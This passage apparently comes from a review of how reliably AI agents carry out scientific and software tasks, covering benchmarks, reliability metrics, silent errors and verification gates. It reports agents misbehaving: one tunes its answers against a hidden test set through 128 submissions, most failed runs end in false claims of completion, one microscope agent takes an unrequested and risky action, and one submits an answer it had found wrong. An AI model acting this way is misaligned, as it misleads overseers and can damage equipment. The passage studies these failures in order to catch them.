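All three stopped after at most 50 iterations. ReAct with Grok-3 beta had the best total score, which combines 17 measures ranging from code quality to time taken. The worst combination was ReAct with DeepSeek-V3. The model could not call the tools properly in this scaffold, and the agent treated the absence of a call as the end of the task. This combination failed completely, so the researchers excluded it from further analyses. An agent that judges its own completion can therefore do well with a capable model, but it has no protection against a model that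 can't produce a valid call.

ReAct also needed two to three times as many rounds of interaction and correction as the other two. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the stopping decision, because the scaffolds also differ in their prompts, the number of agents and the way they look up documentation. Liu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by removing single parts from AutoGen and keeping Grok-3 beta as the model. Letting the agents speak in any order did not change the success rate. Ending the run at the first code error, instead of letting the agent correct it, greatly reduced it, even on fairly simple tasks.

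The final results often differed from those of the reference scripts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest average similarity was about 0.4. A different but valid choice, such as another rule for discarding damaged cells, also lowers the similarity, so this score does not mean that 40% of the analyses were right. For some tasks the researchers also compared the output with known biological labels, and the two measures mostly rose and fell together. Many failures began in data preparation. In one task the agent had to convert gene names into Ensembl identifiers before matching cells to places in a tissue. It skipped the conversion, and the later training step failed.

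Four of the models completed the whole benchmark three times. With Grok-3 beta and GPT-4.1, the similarity score for most tasks did not change between runs, and any variation stayed within 10%. No task that scored poorly in one run scored well in another. Comparing answers between runs would therefore have revealed few of these errors.

Success also depends on the tools an agent receives. *MDCrow* (2026) describes an agent with more than 40 tools for setting up and analysing molecular dynamics simulations. The agent completed 72% of its test tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the open model Llama 405B. A language model with only a Python interpreter and the necessary packages completed 28%. The researchers scored the results by hand because they found such workflows hard to assess correctly any other way.

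### Operating an atomic force microscope

When an agent controls an instrument, a wrong step can break something. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by scanning it with a very fine tip. A planning agent passed each request to one of two others. One wrote Python code to control the microscope, and the other improved and analysed the images. The benchmark had 100 tasks. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

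Each agent attempted every task three times, and a task counted as solved only if all three trials succeeded (pass^3). GPT-4o scored 65% and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 33%.

In an analysis of GPT-4o's errors that treats all 300 trials separately, the error rate is 29%, so 71% of the trials succeeded. If every trial had had an independent 71% chance of success, only 36% of the tasks would have passed all three trials. In fact 65% did, so the successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Those 65 tasks account for 195 of the 213 successful trials. The other tasks succeeded in 18 of their 105 trials, or 17%. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero, which probably made the trials more alike.

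This calculation uses both figures as the paper defines them. The breakdown by task type seems to follow a different rule, because GPT-4o's score of 56.7% on ten calculation tasks equals 17 of 30 trials but doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks. GPT-4o scored 88.3% on tasks that needed only the instrument's documentation, 33.3% on image analysis, and 23.3% on tasks that combined the two.

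Knowing materials science did not ensure that a model could run the experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outperformed the other models in earlier question-and-answer tests on the subject, but here it failed in 52% of trials, most often because the planner sent the work to the wrong agent.

GPT-4o's most common error was faulty code, which it wrote in 21.7% of trials. In another 5.7%, it did not follow its instructions. In one trial, the agent was supposed to change only the cantilever, the small arm that carries the tip, but it also moved the tip, which could have caused damage. Mandal and colleagues call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking". Some of these trials may still have ended with the right result, so a benchmark that scored only the result would have missed them. As a precaution, the researchers withheld the documentation for operations that could seriously damage the microscope,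 such as laser alignment.

### Focusing an X-ray microscope

A newer model did well on a more limited task. *Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5 that operated an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source, a research facility near Chicago. The agent had to focus the microscope by moving a lens. After each move, it scanned across a thin line on a test sample, and software calculated the width of the line in the scan. A narrower line meant better focus. The agent moved the lens in steps of 2 mm until the line became wider again, then searched the last interval in smaller steps. It visited eight positions and stopped near the best one.

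One run on the instrument does not give a success rate, so the researchers repeated the task five times in a simulation. The lens started at position 8, and the best position was 3.5. All five runs ended close to the best position. The least accurate stopped early, at 3.

In a second experiment, the agent had to find a star-shaped pattern on a sample too large to capture in one image. It found the star after eight images but left it slightly off centre. The star's centre was already visible in the seventh image, and a person could have read its coordinates off the axes and moved there in one step.

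When an agent replies without a tool call, this system's scaffold keeps the run going and sends reminders until the agent either calls a tool or ends the run by writing an agreed word such as "TERMINATE". The same rule would probably have kept Qwen3.7-max's four-turn run going, because that agent never claimed to have finished the research. But it can't stop an agent from explicitly ending a run too early, as happened in the simulation.

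Nobody appears to have published a completion rate for a current frontier model on a physical scientific instrument. The microscope study has the right design, with many tasks and repeated trials, but its models are two years old. The X-ray study used a more recent model, but on only a few tasks.

### What one success rate leaves out

Two agents that each succeed in 60% of their runs can differ in reliability. One might always solve the same 60% of tasks, while the other succeeds in three out of five runs of every task. A laboratory could safely give the first agent the tasks it can do, but would have to check all of the second agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to capture such differences, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

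Consistency describes how similar repeated runs are. For outcomes, the measure is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of successful runs on task t. The first agent scores 1. The second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. It also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds by the toss of a coin will score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Other measures in this group compare the actions and costs of repeated runs.

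Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, or made tools fail at random. An agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 48% when the instructions are reworded has a robustness of 0.8.

Predictability measures how well an agent estimates its own chance of success. After each task the agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.79, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a successful run has a higher confidence than a failed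 one.

The safety score is

S = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation,

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of runs still scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall score, where such rare events would disappear in the average. In the microscope study, an unrequested tip movement would count here even if the final image was perfect.

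They applied these measures to 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ran each model five times on each task. Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 general questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning.

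The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page, which presents results from the same project, reports that calibration and safety have improved noticeably but consistency has improved little. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is still substantial for every model. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to solve a task. Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.

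In the reliability study, most models coped well with failing tools but were more sensitive to the wording of the request. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose agents mostly failed to get past permanent faults. The results probably differ because the reliability study's faults occurred at random 20% of the time, so a second attempt would usually work.

Neither benchmark tests scientific work, and each was run in only one scaffold. Research is more like GAIA's open-ended questions than like changing a flight, which would suggest slow progress in reliability, but nobody has yet measured this. The same measures would work just as well for scientific tasks. The microscope study already has the three trials per task needed to estimate consistency, but the 100-task study can't be used for this because each agent attempted each task only once.

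### Why agents do better on long software tasks

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI research also involves long experimental procedures, so length alone can't explain why agents fail in other sciences. Agents have also succeeded outside AI research, as in Han and colleagues' sand simulations, where nearly every session reached its targets.

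This explanation is an inference, because no study has varied these conditions while keeping the model and task length the same. One difference is how quickly and clearly the agent learns that a step has failed. A programmer's agent can often run hundreds of tests in seconds, whereas the chemist's agent has no such test for a reaction energy. The successful scientific agents did have something similar. The X-ray agent got the width of a line after every move, and the agent running sand simulations had laboratory data to match. The single-cell study is consistent with this explanation, since its agents did much worse when they could not respond to error messages.

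Another difference is whether the agent can undo a mistake. It can restore an earlier version of a program or move a lens back, but it can't recover a used-up sample. Applied to 50 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success on the first attempt, the formula for recovery from failed calls shows how much both conditions could matter:

| Conditions | Chance of detecting a failure (d) | Chance that a retry works (r) | Success over 50 steps |
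|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests, reversible steps | 0.99 | 0.95 | 86% |
| Most failures invisible, reversible steps | 0.20 | 0.95 | 13% |
| Irreversible steps | any | 0 | 8% |

The values are invented, but the agent is equally skilled in all three rows.

Human supervision probably also accounts for part of the contrast. Anthropic's estimate covers work that people supervised, whereas most of the scientific agents described here ran without help. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because somebody reviews their output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful under such review, even if its failures are too unpredictable for it to work alone.

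Some of the contrast may also come from the models' ages, since the microscope and single-cell studies used models from 2024 and 2025, while the software results come from late 2026. Current models would probably score higher on the microscope and single-cell tasks, particularly where the older ones failed because of faulty code. Better engineering seems less likely to remove unsupported conclusions, because in the study of 100 research tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had few engineering failures but drew many such conclusions.

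An automatic test can also mislead if an agent can pass it without doing the work correctly. In one of the 100 research tasks, an agent based on GLM-5.2 had to detect attacks on computer networks. It submitted its answers to the scoring service 128 times and kept the settings that scored best on the hidden test data. The score improved, but it no longer showed how well the detector would work on new data.

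## Completed runs with wrong results

An agent can get a wrong result even if every call is valid, every program exits normally and the run reaches its last step. The scaffold detects no problem and delivers the answer as usual, as with the force threshold in the wrong unit.

A wrong result from a completed run is worse for science than a crash. Suppose an agent runs 100 calculations and 20 go wrong. If those 20 crash, the chemist knows which ones to repeat, but if they return plausible numbers, the chemist has to check all 100 to find them.

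Wrong results do more damage when the agent is searching for something rare. Suppose it screens 1,000 catalysts and gets 95% of the values right. Of those 950 correct values, 1% are high enough to be interesting. If 20% of the 50 wrong values are also that high, the shortlist contains nine or ten good catalysts and ten errors.

### Do agents use the results they collect?

One way to reach a wrong answer without an error message is to disregard evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this in a study of more than 25,000 runs. They paired GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B with two scaffolds: ReAct, written as tagged text, and native function calling. The agents worked in eight domains:

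- **Workflows:** molecular simulation, building catalyst surfaces, predicting material properties with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope.
- **Planning:** finding a route to synthesise a molecule.
- **Open inquiry:** identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and working out a hidden circuit of resistors.

The agents did best on workflows with detailed guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built every catalyst surface correctly but failed every time on the two microscope tasks with the least guidance. With ReAct, it identified the ions in 60% of runs with three to five candidates and in 28% of runs with 15 or more.

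The researchers then analysed a sample of ReAct traces, the full records of what the agent wrote, called and received:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the contents as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on. Every tool output counted as evidence.
2. In a second pass, it drew arrows between these items, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. Each arrow needed a supporting quotation, and the instructions told the model to leave out any arrow it was unsure of.
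3. Software searched the resulting graph for patterns. If a piece of evidence had no outgoing arrow, the trace counted as a case of "evidence non-uptake", meaning that the agent had gathered a result and gone on without using it.

In one such trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. A tool gave it 20 possible structures, including the right one. The agent wrote that it would look through the candidates, but then guessed other structures one at a time and simulated their spectra.

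The agent failed to use evidence it had in 68% of the traces. The rate was 82% for workflows, 66% for planning and 60% for open inquiry. In 71% of traces the agent never revised a hypothesis, and in 53% it stated at least one hypothesis that it didn't test.

Sometimes an agent notices that its answer conflicts with the data and submits it anyway. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule, an isopropyl ester. One simulated signal came from six hydrogen atoms, but the corresponding measured signal came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it gave the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors. No tool had failed at that point, so the scaffold had no error to respond to.

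### What the 68% measures

The figure is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignore. If each trace contains 20 results and each result has an independent 5.5% chance of going unused, 68% of traces will contain at least one unused result.

The labelling rules also count some harmless behaviour. The labeller may draw an arrow from evidence to a hypothesis, a judgment or a commitment, but not to the next test. If an agent looks up the identifier of a crystal structure and passes it straight to the next tool, it has used the result, but the labeller can't draw an arrow unless the agent also writes down an interpretation. A message confirming that a file has been saved also counts as evidence, though an agent rarely has reason to discuss it. Both cases are probably more common in workflows, which may explain why the workflow rate is the highest.

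A comparison between the models also suggests that the measure doesn't track wrong answers. The success rates here are simple averages over the 17 published combinations of domain and difficulty:

| | Success with ReAct | Success with native calls | Evidence non-uptake (ReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% | 35% |

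The model with the lowest rate of non-uptake (leaving a result unused) was by far the least successful in the same scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls, so it had more chances for non-uptake. The published rates combine successful and failed runs, so they don't show whether non-uptake makes failure more likely. They are also not entirely consistent, because the appendix text gives a rate of 88% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

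Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 traces and agreed on 92.6% of them. They would often have agreed by chance, because they judged nearly all the labels correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.067 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the experts hardly agreed on which labels were wrong. They also seem to have reviewed the arrows the model had drawn, whereas non-uptake depends on missing arrows. The model that assigned the labels was also one of the three under test.

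The individual traces are better evidence than the percentage. They show that agents sometimes overlook or override a decisive result, but we can't tell from this study how often that leads to a wrong answer.

### Does the model matter more than the scaffold?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model largely determines both performance and behaviour, and that better scaffolds alone won't fix the reasoning. Their main support is a statistical analysis in two stages. First, the models answered multiple-choice questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and some testing reasoning. The chance of a correct answer was modelled as

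P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability in that domain, b the difficulty of the question, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The second stage predicted success on the actual tasks from these abilities, the domain and its difficulty, the scaffold, and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and difficulty for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the length of the descriptions for 0.1%.

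With only three models, the analysis can't separate reasoning ability from the models' other differences, such as their training in tool use, so the 41.4% is best read as the effect of switching models.

A more serious problem with the 1.5% is that the analysis gives each scaffold the same effect for all models, although the table above shows that the effect differed greatly between them. Switching scaffolds changed the average success of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o by four points or less, but raised that of GPT-OSS-120B from 4% to 32%. On the catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS-120B went from 0% to 100%. It also overtook GPT-4o, so the ranking of the models depended on the scaffold.

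Formatting errors probably explain much of this. GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses, such as invalid JSON or ReAct output with missing closing tags, in 41% of its traces, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers deliberately left out constrained decoding and automatic repair, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

The study also compared only two scaffolds, which ran the same basic loop with the same tools. Corral, the software behind the study, offers scaffolds for planning and reflection, but the study didn't compare them. It also didn't test any scaffold that checks the work before accepting an answer.

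The 1.5% also excludes the effect of tool design, because the study treats tools as part of the environment. The figure is therefore not a reason for developers to neglect tools. An earlier study with the same software, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, covered four domains and also found little difference between ReAct and tool calling. It found that how closely the available tools matched the task, measured by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of text), mattered more.

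### Starting from another run's steps

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through a task. They took earlier runs, some successful and some failed, and replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, with real tool calls. The new agent continued from there without knowing that the steps weren't its own.

In the machine-learning tasks, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise the success rate. In identifying molecules and ions, agents improved only when they were given nearly the whole run. The researchers see this as evidence that the model's reasoning is the limiting factor. But the first steps of identifying a molecule usually just request a spectrum, which the agent would have requested anyway, and an agent given all but the last step has little left to work out. The experiment may mostly show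 how late in each task the decisive step comes.

When agents were given nearly all of a failed run to continue, their success rate in identifying molecules and ions fell to 12% or less, although they could still have repeated the tests. In the machine-learning tasks, it stayed at 40% or higher. It seems safer to restart a failed run than to let an agent continue from its own wrong reasoning.

Success also varied between repeated runs. Over 15 attempts per task, pass^k for identifying molecules and ions fell below 5% by k = 4 to 6. The protocol suggests that these attempts covered only tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. If so, a steep decline was inevitable, since an agent that succeeds at a task half the time has a pass^4 of only 6%.

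### Silent errors in astrophysics

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) measured silent errors more directly by comparing agents' results with known answers. They tested CMBAgent, an open-source system for astrophysical research. In 14 tasks, the agent had to use CAMB, a program that calculates properties of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Three setups attempted each task ten times: GPT-4o-mini alone, CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation, and CMBAgent with it.

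The researchers sorted the 420 runs into four types:

| Type | What happened | Visible without a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No valid output file | Yes |
| B | Valid file, but mostly wrong parameters | Only by reading the code |
| C | Mostly right parameters, but inaccurate numbers | Often not |
| D | Parameters and numbers both close to the reference | No error to see |

GPT-4o-mini alone usually failed visibly, and about 91% of its runs were of type A. CMBAgent without documentation produced a valid file in 62% of runs, but about 47% of all its runs were of type C, where the file contains inaccurate numbers despite mostly correct parameters. Around three quarters of its valid files were therefore inaccurate in this way. A system that can run its own code may produce wrong results in cases where it would otherwise have crashed.

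With the documentation, CMBAgent produced a valid file in 96% of runs, and its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 out of 1. Rawat and Flek report that all three versions used GPT-4o-mini, so the improvement came from the scaffold and the information it supplied. The effect is much larger than the 1.5% for ReAct versus native calls, which is a good reason not to apply that figure to scaffolds in general.

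Two tasks account for almost all of the remaining gap. In one, most runs left out a setting that controls the units, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000. Every run also omitted one of the required signals. In the other task, the agent calculated a quantity correctly at each angular scale but then replaced the curve with its average. These tasks scored 0.09 and 0.02, while the other twelve averaged about 0.98. The documentation covered neither the units nor the final processing.

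CMBAgent also attempted four research problems, five times each, in a mode with planning and review. It never flagged a problem that affected its results:

- **Supernovae.** The agent estimated the share of dark energy in the universe very accurately. It also reported a value for the Hubble constant H₀, the present rate of expansion, which these data can't determine. A supernova's apparent brightness depends on its true brightness M and on H₀ only through the combination M − 5 log₁₀ H₀, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other.
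- **A rotating galaxy.** The five estimates of the mass of its dark matter differed by a factor of about 800, and none was close to the published value. Three runs gave implausible values for how concentrated the dark matter is. One run noted that its two parameters were hard to separate, but added no warning to its estimates.
- **Exoplanets.** One run put the mass at which planets stop growing in size at 203 Earth masses, compared with a published value of 127 ± 17. In another run, a parameter was stuck at the edge of its permitted range.
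- **Gravitational lenses.** Four runs produced no usable output. The fifth looked sound, but its main result was about four standard errors from the published value.

Rawat and Flek's prompt specified the Hubble constant as a free parameter, although they describe it as an unauthorised addition. The agent followed the prompt. Its mistake was presenting the result as a measurement, which a careful cosmologist would have objected to.

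GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and four research problems are too few to estimate a failure rate. Current models would probably know more of CAMB's settings without help, but we can't tell from this study whether they would also question a badly posed request.

### How often a claim of completion is false

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on what agents report at the end of a run. It tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows in fields such as quantum chemistry, materials science and biology. Each task supplied fixed data and required the agent to produce a set of files, such as an analysis script, tables, figures and a report, that had to agree with each other. A run passed only if it met every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did best, completing 20 tasks each, and Claude Opus 5 completed 17.

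Ten of the models ran in Claude Code, which gave 970 comparable runs. Of these, 849 failed, and in 641 of the failed runs (75.5%) the final message contained wording that claimed completion. So did 90.1% of the 121 successful runs, or 109. The counts for the two groups give the probability that matters to a reader of such a message:

| | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 109 | 641 | 14.5% |
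| No such claim | 12 | 208 | 5.5% |
| All runs | 121 | 849 | 12.5% |

About 85% of the claims were false by this standard. Reading a claim raises the estimated chance that the run succeeded from 12.5% to 14.5%, so the claim provides almost no information.

However, the standard for passing was very strict. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the qualitative requirements three times, and the average score had to reach 99.9 out of 100. A run that lost one point in one of the three judgments would average 99.7 and fail. This probably explains odd results such as electrochemistry and environmental tasks averaging up to 94.9 without a single pass. Many of the false claims must have come from nearly complete work, but agents also claimed completion in 61.2% of the runs that scored below 50.

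The study has other limits. Each model attempted each task only once, software identified the claims by their wording, and the model used as the judge was also one of those tested. The developers of another tested model, Apodex 1.1 (*Apodex 1.1*, 2026), created the benchmark. Apodex 1.1 completed 12 tasks with its developers' team of agents and 10 in Claude Code, a difference too small to show that the scaffold mattered.

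Error messages were no more reliable than the agents' claims as a sign of whether a run had succeeded. At least one tool call failed in 94.2% of the successful runs and 80.7% of the unsuccessful ones. Runs without errors were therefore less likely to have succeeded than runs with errors, perhaps because agents that test their work more thoroughly also run into more errors.

Su and colleagues also had other models grade how the agents worked, on a scale of 1 to 4. Faithfulness to the results of executed steps was among every model's highest-rated qualities, at 3.95 for Claude Opus 5. Awareness of limits and possible failures was every model's lowest. Faithfulness is a different measure from evidence non-uptake, so these scores don't prove that newer models ignore less evidence, but they suggest that the models' main weakness is now not checking where a result might be wrong.

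Agents using business software can also finish a run without succeeding. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each in a test environment called ThinkingBox. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks (its pass^20 score). Many failed runs ended normally after changing records. Purely silent errors, in which an update succeeded but left the wrong data, were rare for the newest models. They were the main problem in 2% of Claude Opus 5's failures, compared with 28% for the older o3-pro. In most failures, a call or lookup was unsuccessful and the agent didn't recover, sometimes because it carried on as if the call had worked. In principle, a person could have found these errors in the log.

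### What people have to check

Someone who can't rely on the final message or the absence of errors has to check the work itself, and that takes time. Suppose a task takes H hours by hand, checking an agent's version takes c hours, and the agent is right with probability s. If the scientist redoes the task whenever the check fails, the expected time is c + (1 − s)H, so the agent saves time only if

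c < s·H.

If an agent gets an eight-hour analysis right 60% of the time, checking its work must take less than 4.8 hours for the agent to save time. At a 20% success rate, the limit is 1.6 hours. These limits assume that the check finds every error and that a wrong analysis is worthless. If the scientist can repair a wrong analysis, the agent saves more time.

A faster agent doesn't reduce the time a scientist needs to check its results. If each check takes two hours, one scientist can check about four analyses in an eight-hour day, however many the agents produce.

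Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. Anyone who plots CMBAgent's output next to a published curve will notice that the two differ by a factor of 100,000. The galaxy's mass looks reasonable in any single run, but a second run would probably expose the problem. Repeating the supernova analysis doesn't help, because all the completed runs made the same mistake. To catch it, the checker has to know that the data can't determine the Hubble constant.

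## Independent checks before an agent may stop

A scaffold can do some of this checking before a person sees the result, by keeping the run going until the work passes a check. The model that did the work can judge it, a second model can read the record, or a program can check the work against conditions written in advance. These checks differ in how often they accept wrong work and how often they reject finished work.

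### The model itself, a second model or a program

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents judge their own work. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on command-line tasks and located the first complete solution in each run. They then rebuilt the environment as it stood at that point, ran the benchmark's official tests, and compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

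The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs, although the prompt didn't tell them to. The checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of the errors they found. When a check reported an error, there was one 93% of the time. Passes were much less reliable, since only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, compared with 32% of all first solutions. For GPT-5.5, a pass raised the chance of a right solution from 49% to 64%. Checking was still worthwhile, because the average success rate rose from 32% to 57% between the first solution and the last.

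A second model isn't necessarily a better judge of whether an agent has succeeded. Advani counted false claims of success in customer service and also tested whether five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, could detect them. Each judge was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success, regardless of what had happened in the run. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks.

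How well a second model catches faults depends largely on what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A model with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the fault-free originals equally often, since the text was the same. When Mohammadi told it to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Wang and colleagues, in their study of failed runs, conclude that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker didn't use. For example, a model can tell that the ethane optimisation stopped early if it opens the optimiser's log, but not from the chemist's final report alone.

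A program that accepts or rejects work by a fixed rule is often called a gate. It always gives the same result for the same work and needs no model call. Afoud and Wu (2026) point out in *VReAct* that its main weakness is passing any error its rule doesn't express. In their pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model, gates made eight of the nine corrections, but the pilot had only 47 runs.

In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), agents could declare a software repair finished only after executed checks had passed. The rate of false success reports was 0.67%, compared with 33.7% in another scaffold, but more runs stalled. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes one reason for stalling. In a customer-service task, a gate blocked a forbidden action, but the agent kept trying it instead of finding a permitted solution, and failed the task in all five attempts.

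### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a more detailed gate called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). It works in four steps:

1. Before the run, somebody lists the required answers. For each one, the list specifies what the evidence must cover, how many tool results it needs, which calculations are allowed and how large a numerical error is acceptable. The agent can't change this list.
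2. During the run, software records the tool results in a ledger. Each entry, called a receipt, identifies the call, the value and its place in the output, whether the call succeeded, and what the value refers to. It also contains hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal later changes to the data.
3. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate. For every required answer, it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that leads from them to the value.
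4. A program checks that the certificate matches the task and the ledger, that no answer is missing, and that every cited receipt exists, succeeded and refers to the right thing. It then replays each calculation from the recorded values. The run ends as complete only if everything agrees. Otherwise, the program returns "continue" with its reasons.

For the reaction-energy example, the list would contain one answer in kilojoules per mole. It would require three energy receipts, one for each molecule, all computed with B3LYP/6-31G* from converged structures. If the energies are in hartree, the calculation to replay is

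ΔE = [E(ethane) − E(ethylene) − E(hydrogen)] × 2,625.5 kJ/mol.

Liu's version allows sums, differences and ratios but lists no unit conversion, so the chemist would have to add this formula. The check would then treat the mistakes from earlier sections as follows:

| Mistake | Would the program refuse to end the run? |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves out the energy of hydrogen. | Yes, because a receipt is missing. |
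| It uses a PBE energy for ethane. | Yes, because the receipt has the wrong method. |
| It subtracts in the wrong order. | Yes, because the replay gives the opposite sign. |
| The ethane optimisation didn't converge. | Only if the list requires `converged: true`. |
| The force threshold was in the wrong unit. | Only if the list limits the largest remaining force and gives the unit. |
| The hydrogen atoms of ethane were lined up. | Only if the list requires a frequency calculation. |

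In the last three cases, every receipt is genuine and the arithmetic is right, so the program catches the mistake only if the chemist anticipated it. Even the unconverged run could pass if the software that fills the ledger treats `status: finished` as success.

### Two experiments with ECT

Liu tested ECT on generated tasks, such as looking up a value, adding up records or comparing two periods. In the first experiment, each of 36 tasks had one version that was ready to end and eight versions with a fault. The faults included a missing answer, evidence about the wrong entity and a citation of a receipt that didn't exist. ECT approved none of the 288 faulty versions, while the main comparison, a stopping rule from an existing code repository, approved 252. Both approved all 36 versions without a fault.

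Liu's "critic core" approved 252 of the 288 faulty versions, seven of the eight for every task, and so did a rule that accepted any claim of completion. This result shows little about model critics, because in this experiment the critic core decided every case by built-in shortcuts, without calling a model. The full-trace critic, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash read the complete record, is a better comparison. It approved 56 of the 288 faulty versions and refused to end 18 of the 36 finished ones.

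Liu also removed ECT's checks one at a time. Without the replay, ECT approved all 36 versions with an altered value, and without the check for missing answers, it approved all 36 versions with a gap.

The second experiment let the agent continue after a refusal. It used new tasks, each with a finished and an unfinished starting point, and ran each method three times from each starting point. The main analysis covers 22 tasks, so each method had 66 runs from each starting point. The "controller" in the table is the critic core with its surrounding program, which allows one attempt at recovery.

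| | Stopped too early (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Didn't accept finished work (of 66) | Turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic core | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Full-trace critic | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

The second model stopped prematurely less often than the controller, but it rejected so much finished work that it had the fewest completions. ECT avoided both errors. It added 0.9 turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run compared with the controller.

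ECT prevented 40 false endings but completed only five more runs than the controller, a difference that could be due to chance. Assuming both methods completed all 66 runs that began with finished work, the controller completed 26 of the runs that began with unfinished work and stopped too early in the other 40. ECT completed 31 of them and left 35 open. ECT's main benefit is therefore that the user knows which runs are unfinished.

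These results probably overstate how well ECT would do elsewhere. The tasks are synthetic, and Liu acknowledges choosing faults that match the checks. Both experiments used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, and a current model might be a much better critic. ECT also can't detect a missing requirement or false data. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the ledger will record the wrong temperatures, and every calculation will replay correctly.

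### When good judgments only add cost

ECT can prevent a run from ending, but a scaffold can also use a cheap model to advise the agent. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, October 2026) tested this with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Software consulted a controller after repeated failures, after repeated commands or outputs, every ten steps, and whenever the agent asked to finish. During the run, the controller could choose to continue, investigate, recover or abandon the task. When the agent asked to finish, the controller could accept or ask it to verify its work. Unless a choice ended the run, it only added a short piece of general advice to the conversation.

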